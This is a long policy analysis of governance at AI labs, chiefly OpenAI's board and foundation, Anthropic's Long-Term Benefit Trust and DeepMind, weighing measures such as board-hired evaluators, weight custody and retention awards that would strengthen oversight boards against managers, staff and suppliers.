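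The fines could be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, so they would owe a total of $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation. The total would be much higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a judge to order it to change its practices. Such an order would bind the company even if the Foundation's directors preferred not to act.

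Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, although it had promised his office "timely information about its operations" in the 2025 agreement. If his account is accurate, the state did not get the information it needed from the regular meetings. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified.

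A separate California law, SB 53, lets the state penalise AI developers that break their own published safety policies. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. But OpenAI wrote a narrower policy for this law in May 2026. Not For Private Gain points out that this policy omits some promises in the Preparedness Framework, such as halting development of a model that reaches critical capabilities. The state may therefore be unable to use SB 53 to enforce those promises.

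At the start of his complaint, Bonta refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI". Suing both might make the Foundation's directors supervise the company more closely, since the Foundation could also have to pay penalties. But it also gives the two a common defence and the Foundation a reason not to disclose what the SSC knew before the attack.

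## Anthropic's trust and DeepMind's bid for independence

No charity owns Anthropic or Google DeepMind, two of OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust that chooses most of its directors, and DeepMind belongs to Google. If staff, suppliers and investors have the same influence over decisions at these companies as at OpenAI, that influence does not come from nonprofit ownership.

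### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the business, elects and removes a majority of the directors. Stokel-Walker puts that majority at four of seven. The seven founders control the election of the other three through a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

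| Share class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four directors | None |
| F | A company the founders own | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| A | The public and the founders | The other 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | None |

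The founders' votes far exceed their ownership. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Those figures imply that the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Any four of them can decide how to use the 50.1% of votes. If no majority of founders agrees, those votes follow the public's. The founders' share of the votes ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the arrangement for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no end date.

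The Trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She is a founder, the company's president and the chair of its board.

### The trustees and their empty seats

Anthropic's board appointed the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have elected one another to one-year terms, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

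The Trust's membership has changed quickly. Two of the first five trustees left without immediate replacements. Anthropic announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment in January 2026, but Lichtenberg's October list of trustees did not include him. It named four people: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

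The Trust was also slow to use its right to appoint directors. In 2023 it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, due to rise to two and then three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), which Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote. The third seat was due eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion. *Amoral Drift* estimates that Anthropic had raised that much by mid-2024, so the Trust could have had a majority by early 2025. But one of the Trust's current directors, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, joined only in April 2026, according to the notice reproduced in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

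In early October 2026, one of the four board seats filled by the Trust was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders, and found that the chief executive, Daniela's brother Dario Amodei, broke ties. So the Trust had the right to elect a majority, but Amodei would have decided an evenly split vote on a release.

### Changing the Trust, and what it receives

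When Anthropic set up the Trust, it let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow as the Trust gained power. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an AI-checked reference page, gives the threshold before November 2025 as 75% of most voting stock, with a second route that relied on majorities of the founders' and investors' shares. Anthropic did not publish the full terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

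Anthropic filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders can still overrule the Trust, but only together with the employees, who vote through their Class E shares. Public shareholders cannot overrule it. This makes the trustees more secure, since outside investors were once part of the majority that could overrule them. But the two groups that still can are the managers the Trust is supposed to check and the people who work for them.

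The law gives the trustees little outside support. With a charity, a state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but according to *Amoral Drift*, only Anthropic and long-standing groups of its stockholders can sue to enforce the Trust. They might sue if the trustees cost the company money, but they have little reason to do so if the trustees let it release something dangerous.

The Trust is entitled to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. It also advises the board and executives, which should give it some informal knowledge of the company. But like OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees might not hear about a problem if staff consider it routine.

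The Trust's share pays nothing, and Anthropic (2026) emphasises that the trustees hold no equity. This protects them from the temptation that OpenAI's critics see in the Foundation's $167 billion. It also means that the Trust, unlike the Foundation, has no fortune to spend on its own experts, so it presumably relies on Anthropic to pay for any it uses. The Trust does have a public platform, because Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trustees.

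### If the Trust's directors tried to stop a release

Suppose the Trust has filled all four seats, and its four directors outvote the other three to hold back a model that Amodei wants to release. Anthropic created the Trust for moments when a decision has consequences far beyond the company, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls "key junctures". The order to hold back the model would still have to pass the same four-part test as Altman's dismissal.

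Executives would have to carry it out. A company's board can normally overrule its managers, but Frazier had seen no explicit rule that Anthropic's board decides on releases. The trustees could not step in, because Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions, but this probably refers to changes in the company's structure. The directors would be better informed than the trustees. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

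Staff might not oppose the order. Many Anthropic employees reportedly think the strongest internal models are unsafe to release, and an order to wait doesn't require them to follow an unfamiliar leader. But they own shares, and since the listing they can see what a delay costs them. If they did object, they could join the founders in voting to overrule the Trust, an option OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival. Employees who left together for a competitor would therefore lose the votes they could use against the Trust, so angry employees would do better to stay and vote.

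Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic and supply its computing, could put pressure on the company without voting. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets. If Anthropic held back a model and missed a revenue target as a result, Google could withhold the money, much as SoftBank could have done if OpenAI had missed its deadline.

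Anthropic could bear such a loss more easily than OpenAI could. Mowshowitz calculates that it has $131 billion on hand, more than four times the $30 billion from Google, and it has several suppliers. But he estimates that it has committed to about $800 billion of computing, including the $417 billion of future leases reported by Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to cover up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent with loans at 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. Anthropic could therefore afford to hold back one model for a few months, but a long halt would leave it with growing debts and less revenue to pay them.

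As an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it, Google loses when Anthropic sells less, but a delay would also help Google because its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's. Google might therefore accept an order to stop more calmly than Microsoft accepted Altman's dismissal.

The last part of the test is whether the board would survive. Public shareholders could sell their shares or sue, but neither they nor the founders acting alone could remove the Trust's directors. OpenAI's directors were also safe from removal in 2023, but they resigned anyway. At Anthropic, though, if the four directors resigned under pressure, the trustees could appoint four others who supported the order. For the order to fail, either the trustees would also have to give way, or the founders and employees would have to overrule them by vote.

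An order to stop one release therefore seems more likely to hold at Anthropic than it would have been at OpenAI in 2023, if the seats are filled and the staff are divided or sympathetic. An order to dismiss Amodei would be much riskier, because the other founders and the staff might unite against it.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's measures "voluntary and unilateral actions we have taken".

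Very little is known about the Trust's part in the delay. The trustees may have asked for it, advised on it, or only received notice of management's decision. Their right to advance notice could well have applied, since postponing a major model affects the business.

The delay does show that Anthropic can give something up for the sake of caution. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. But even if the trustees suggested the delay, the chief executive supported it, so it is poor evidence of what would happen without his support.

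### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

DeepMind, a London AI lab, tried to get independent oversight after Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of the sale, under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity.

DeepMind's managers later sought a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of the Journal's report, the options included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, called off the talks in late April 2021 over the managers' demand for greater independence. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives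 would review DeepMind's work.

Alphabet had little reason to grant DeepMind independence. It owned DeepMind's research, paid its costs and supplied its computing, and DeepMind's managers were offering little in return for control. Hassabis had more leverage in 2013, when he could still refuse to sell. After the sale, the main thing he and his colleagues could withhold was their own work. There is no public sign that they threatened to leave together, and a team that left would have had to find new money and chips and start again without its models.

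Google later brought DeepMind closer by merging it in April 2023 with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to compete with ChatGPT. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as head of the combined unit. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said his main focus was "delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

An engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis, and other staff described pressure to move work to Google's base in California. Google disputed that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Even if Google is right, DeepMind has this autonomy only because Google allows it. Several prominent researchers have since left for Anthropic, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis. These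 departures have not forced Google to change course.

### What the comparison isolates

Google had formal control of DeepMind, owned its research and provided its money and computing, so Google's refusal to grant it independence held without a public crisis. OpenAI's board had formal control in 2023 but depended on others for nearly everything else. Anthropic's trustees are in much the same position as OpenAI's board was, although no charity is involved. Staff, suppliers and investors therefore seem to gain leverage when those with the right to decide do not control the resources needed to carry on, whatever the lab's legal form. Nonprofit ownership affects other things, such as whether a state can sue on the public's behalf and whether the overseers have wealth of their own.

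Two cases cannot establish this firmly. The Trust has not had a public fight with management, so any account of how it would fare in one is a prediction from documents. At DeepMind the dispute was over who should have control, and no independent overseer ever gave an order that Google could obey or resist. Unlike OpenAI, Google also has a large, profitable business besides AI and could have survived losing much of DeepMind's staff in 2021, which may explain its firmness just as well.

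Google controls DeepMind effectively, but for its own purposes, so DeepMind is also no model for protecting a public mission. DeepMind's managers had wanted independent oversight because they did not want one company to have that much say.

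## Measures that would give an oversight board leverage of its own

A board gains leverage by controlling something the company needs, or by no longer needing something that managers, staff or suppliers provide. Most published proposals come from critics of OpenAI and concern information and money. The ideas below about computing contracts, model weights, hiring, equity and succession are analysis and have no well-known published proponent. They mostly adapt arrangements from other industries.

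### Staff and lawyers who work for the board

According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), its newly independent Safety and Security Committee would learn about risks through briefings from company leaders on safety evaluations for major releases and through regular contact with the safety teams. Three of the committee's four original members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, now also sit on OpenAI's board.

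Not For Private Gain proposed in November 2025 that the OpenAI Foundation give the committee full-time staff and consulting experts. It also called for a Foundation chief executive with safety expertise and no role in the company, which would rule out Altman. In September 2026 it asked whether the Foundation had its own lawyers. In November 2023, an OpenAI lawyer had told Toner that she would breach her duties unless she resigned. A board with its own counsel could have asked for a second opinion that evening.

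The OpenAI Foundation could hire its own specialists to oversee the company without a new agreement, because it already has the right to see the company's research and models and to talk to its employees. Fifty specialists might cost $50 million a year. There is no public sign that OpenAI has adopted this proposal. The best objection comes from Adams and Ferreira's model, in which managers tell a stricter board less. That matters less if the board's staff can read test results and incident logs themselves.

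Not For Private Gain also proposes that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons when it decides on an important release. This would cost almost nothing, and a later investigator could see whether the committee had considered only the mission. But directors who expect a court to read their notes may write very little.

### Hearing from employees

One OpenAI director learned of Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test only because an employee mentioned it in a hallway. A committee could make such conversations routine by privately interviewing randomly chosen staff (again, this is analysis). Suppose five people in a department of 100 know of a problem. If the committee interviews ten people, it has a 42% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If it does this every quarter, the chance over a year is 88%.

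The calculation assumes that people who know of a problem will mention it. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the SSC and two other safety bodies that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and denied being the source of a press leak. This is one side of a dispute, but the fear they describe would make interviews much less useful.

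Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. But the law covers only employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, so it probably wouldn't protect an executive who complains, as Murati did, that the chief executive had misreported legal advice.

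A stronger version would let any employee report to the committee's own lawyer and would require the committee's consent before the company dismissed anyone who had recently made a report. However, employees who expect to be dismissed for good reasons could file a report to protect themselves.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

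In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators and called on its rivals to do the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who use company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication.

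OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main audience | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, including how far AI speeds up AI research | The public | Anthropic can redact evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | The public | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
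| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers | It mainly serves the people whose work it examines |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The public | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | The public and the SSC | It can publish nothing about internal-only models |

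Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to assess OpenAI on terms that give OpenAI's board a direct role. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, and that Transluce can take disputes over access to the committee. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get more access. Transluce therefore reports partly to the board, while management controls what it can see.

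METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why it matters that a board receives the full version of an assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and explain what it had left out, but readers could not check much of the reasoning. Directors already have a duty to keep company secrets, so there is little reason to redact their copy.

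Many researchers think that OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the groups OpenAI chose but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

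SE Gyges raises a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few people, close social ties to Anthropic's staff, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't expel its supervisors. METR's main leverage is that it can publish, and that people would notice if Anthropic expelled it.

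The board could fix part of this by hiring the assessors itself. Since 2002, US law has made a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. If the Foundation did the same with Transluce or METR, OpenAI's managers could no longer end the work by themselves. But they would still run the computers and could delay access, and few groups are qualified to do the assessments.

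### Money that does not depend on the share price

The coalition Eyes on OpenAI has proposed that the Foundation diversify its assets. A smaller step would be to guarantee a budget for oversight. In this report's own version of that idea, the Foundation could put money into a separate fund that pays only for oversight and that the company cannot touch. If the fund spent 4% of its assets each year, it would need $1.25 billion to provide $50 million a year indefinitely. That is about 0.75% of the Foundation's $167 billion.

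Facebook did something similar in 2019, when it put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post. The company could not take that money back if it disliked a ruling, but it could still choose whether to give more, as it did in 2022. A fund large enough to last would avoid that dependence on the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust needs a separate fund for oversight more than the OpenAI Foundation does, because the Trust's stake in Anthropic pays it nothing. The best objection to such a fund, which applies mainly to OpenAI, is that the Foundation's directors could pay for oversight today, so a separate fund would help only if later directors wanted to spend less.

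### Computing contracts and custody of model weights

Banks that finance power stations and toll roads often sign direct agreements with the builders and suppliers. If the borrower defaults, the supplier keeps working and takes instructions from the bank for a time. An oversight board could ask a cloud company for the same kind of agreement. The company would promise to keep serving the lab for, say, 90 days after a change of chief executive, and to stop running a particular model if the board told it to in writing. It would also waive penalties for computing the lab did not use because of a safety halt.

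No leading lab is known to have such terms. A supplier that has built data centres for OpenAI would want compensation for the risk that a board might leave them idle. OpenAI would also have to reopen contracts worth $730 billion. And a supplier that sided with management could break its promise and pay damages years later, after the dispute was over.

Custody of the model weights would give the board something to withhold. The company would encrypt the weights and divide the key among itself, the board and an independent custodian, so that any two of the three parts would unlock them. The custodian would normally use its part only with the board's approval, but a court could order it to help if the board lost its part or refused to act. Software companies already leave source code with neutral agents on similar conditions.

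If a board held the keys to a model's weights, its permission to run the model would have to expire regularly, perhaps every week, because the weights stay unlocked while the model is running. A missed renewal could then cut off hundreds of millions of users. Custody also works badly during training, when the weights change constantly across thousands of chips. At OpenAI, it would also leave a gap because Microsoft has its own licence to the models until 2032.

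### Limits on hiring

The most direct answer to Microsoft's 2023 job offer would be a rule against such offers, but California law makes this very difficult. The state voids almost any contract that prevents people from working in their profession, including an agreement not to join a competitor. Since 2024 this has applied even to contracts signed in another state. OpenAI therefore couldn't have used a contract to stop its staff from moving to Microsoft.

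OpenAI could instead ask its partners not to hire them. But under American competition law, a bare agreement between employers not to hire each other's staff is illegal whatever its purpose. In 2010 the Justice Department acted against six technology companies, including Apple and Google, over promises not to approach each other's employees. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle the employees' claims.

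Courts are more tolerant of a hiring limit that supports a genuine joint project. They weigh the limit's benefits to competition against its harm, and California's Supreme Court adopted a similar test in 2020 for restraints between businesses. OpenAI could argue that it would not let Microsoft's engineers work beside its researchers without some protection against Microsoft hiring those researchers away. The clause would have to be narrow, such as a ban on Microsoft offering jobs to OpenAI's whole workforce within 90 days of a change of chief executive.

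Safety probably would not work as a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, because competition law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. A narrow clause would also bind only Microsoft, leaving Google or Salesforce free to recruit. If OpenAI signed similar clauses with every large employer, the clauses would look much more like the agreements the Justice Department attacked.

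It would be safer for OpenAI to restrict Microsoft's use of its technology than to restrict Microsoft's hiring. Microsoft could still hire anyone, but its licence would not let it use OpenAI's models and code with a team hired in a mass departure. Employees would remain free to leave, and the charity would regain some of the power to withhold the technology that it gave up in the licence. A court might still object if the restriction mainly discouraged hiring, and Microsoft would have little reason to agree without a large concession.

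### Equity that does not depend on one leader

In 2023 many OpenAI employees could expect to sell their stakes at a good price only if Altman returned. A board could make such payouts depend less on who is chief executive by holding share sales on fixed dates, with buyers who agree beforehand not to withdraw if the chief executive changes. The buyers would pay less in return. No agreement could stop the shares from losing value if investors believed the company was worth less without its leader.

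The company could also promise a retention award to everyone who stays for a year after a change of leadership. California lets employers reward people for staying. The company should pay the award at the end of that year, because a law that took effect in January 2026 restricts contracts that make workers repay money if they leave.

In the earlier example, a job at a fully staffed OpenAI is worth 100, and its value falls as colleagues leave. A guaranteed job elsewhere is worth 60. If a retention award is worth r, an employee should leave only if the share of colleagues who go, s, is high enough that

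60 > 100(1 − s) + r, which means s > 0.4 + r/100.

An award worth 30 raises the tipping point from 40% to 70%. The award has to be large, and a rich competitor can cancel its effect by offering more. It would also pay people to stay under a bad new chief executive when they had good reason to leave.

### Preparing to replace a chief executive

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have a succession policy that covers emergencies. An oversight board could go further and, every year, name someone who has agreed to run the company for at least 90 days if the board removes the chief executive. Asking every year makes the question routine, so it doesn't reveal a plan to remove anyone. Without such an agreement, an interim chief executive may quickly side with the person removed, as Mira Murati did after OpenAI's board appointed her to replace Sam Altman in 2023. A successor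 named in advance may still change sides, however, and nobody can force a person to lead.

The board could also decide beforehand what would trigger an outside inquiry, such as two documented cases in which the chief executive gave directors false information about safety approvals. Setting the triggers in advance would make it harder to portray the inquiry as a personal attack. The list could not cover everything, because a clever executive could stay just inside the written limits.

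Drafting a public statement takes only some lawyers' time. The statement should describe events that directors witnessed themselves and explain how the inquiry will hear the other side. Market Basket's board had such statements ready in 2025.

OpenAI's agreement with California requires 21 days' notice of certain changes, but not of the chief executive's dismissal. A few hours' confidential notice would be enough for the attorney general's staff to answer the first calls from reporters and investors, at least by confirming that the charity had the right to act. More notice would increase the risk of a leak. The attorney general, who is elected, might still prefer to say nothing about a popular executive.

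### Duties that outsiders can enforce

All these arrangements depend on a board or company agreeing to them and not later undoing them. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would use in-house and outside experts and require regular audits. They model it on the audit committee that listed companies must have.

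Fan and Nguyen admit that the rule would impose costs on start-ups that need all their money to compete, but think the danger justifies it. No state is known to have adopted it. A committee alone would not solve the problem, since OpenAI already has one and its members still depend on managers for information. Experts with no ties to the companies are also scarce. But the advantage of a duty that applies to every developer, compared with an agreement with a single company, is that no developer can escape it by choosing a weaker structure.

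Because a charity controls OpenAI, attorneys general could use their existing powers to demand some of the other measures there, such as written reasons for releases. No charity controls Anthropic, and its programme for outside evaluators rests on its own promise and a pledge that AI companies made to the White House. A statute could give evaluators a right to stay and a duty to report to the directors, which would answer Gyges's objection about authority. The statute would also need public inspectors with enough skill to judge the evaluators' work.

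### November 2023 with three measures in place

Suppose that OpenAI's board had put three of these measures in place by the autumn of 2023: its own lawyer and two investigators, a successor who had already agreed to serve, and a retention award worth 30 in the example. Suppose also that Microsoft's contracts were unchanged.

Suspending Altman might have gone differently if the outside directors had had their own investigators. After Sutskever raised his concerns, the investigators would have checked the safety committee's records on GPT-4 and spoken to two employees, including Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department. If each person consulted had a 10% chance of alerting Altman, the risk of a leak would have been 19%, compared with 47% for the six people the directors might have consulted. The directors would then have dropped the claims they couldn't confirm, suspended Altman with pay,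 described two incidents in public, and promised staff that an outside firm would hear his side.

They would still have to remove Altman and Brockman from the board. Otherwise, if Sutskever changed his mind, the six directors would split three against three and could do nothing further.

On Saturday Microsoft prepares its subsidiary, as it did in reality. If employees again expect about 48% of their colleagues to leave, they now do better by staying, because the award has raised the tipping point to 70%. Microsoft can lower the tipping point back to 40% by raising the value of its offer from 60 to 90, and it was prepared to spend $25 billion.

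| Threat | What improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave together | They have money and an inquiry to wait for | Microsoft can offer more |
| The new chief executive changes sides | The successor has already agreed to serve | The promise is unenforceable |
| Microsoft withholds cooperation | Very little | Its computing, its licence and its veto over a merger |
| Investors cancel the share sale | They know more about the reasons | They can still walk away |
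| A director changes sides | The evidence is stronger | Fear that the company will collapse |

With these three measures, the board would probably have lasted longer than five days, and it might have kept Altman away until the inquiry ended. His return would then have depended more on the inquiry's findings. But Microsoft could still have defeated the board if it had been willing to pay enough, since none of the measures affects what Microsoft owned or supplied. A limit on Microsoft's licence would have helped more than any of them, but it would also have been the hardest to obtain.

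### When the board is wrong or captured

The general objection to these measures is that a stronger board can do more damage. If OpenAI's 2023 directors had also controlled the model weights and the suppliers, they might have destroyed the charity's whole business by acting on their poorly checked case against Altman.

A captured board could be worse still. Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power over appointments strengthens them against large shareholders such as Microsoft but does little for the mission. It cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers to fend off a takeover by Musk. Giving the board custody of the weights would carry the same risk, since managers who controlled the board could use that custody to keep everyone else out.

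One reply is that the measures differ in how much they depend on having a good board. Technical staff, lawyers and protected reporting make an honest board less likely to be wrong, and they leave more evidence if the board is captured. Custody and supplier clauses make all of a board's orders easier to enforce, including foolish ones. It therefore makes sense to give a board better information first, and more power to enforce its decisions only after it has used that information well.

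Another reply is that a board can have the power to pause a release without the power to run the company. A mistaken pause is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken release. Pausing still has drawbacks, because patients may wait longer for a useful medical tool and a less careful competitor may take the lead.

A board's emergency orders could also expire after 60 days unless the board renewed them and gave the attorney general written reasons. That would limit the harm from a bad order, but managers who opposed a good one would know how long they had to hold out.
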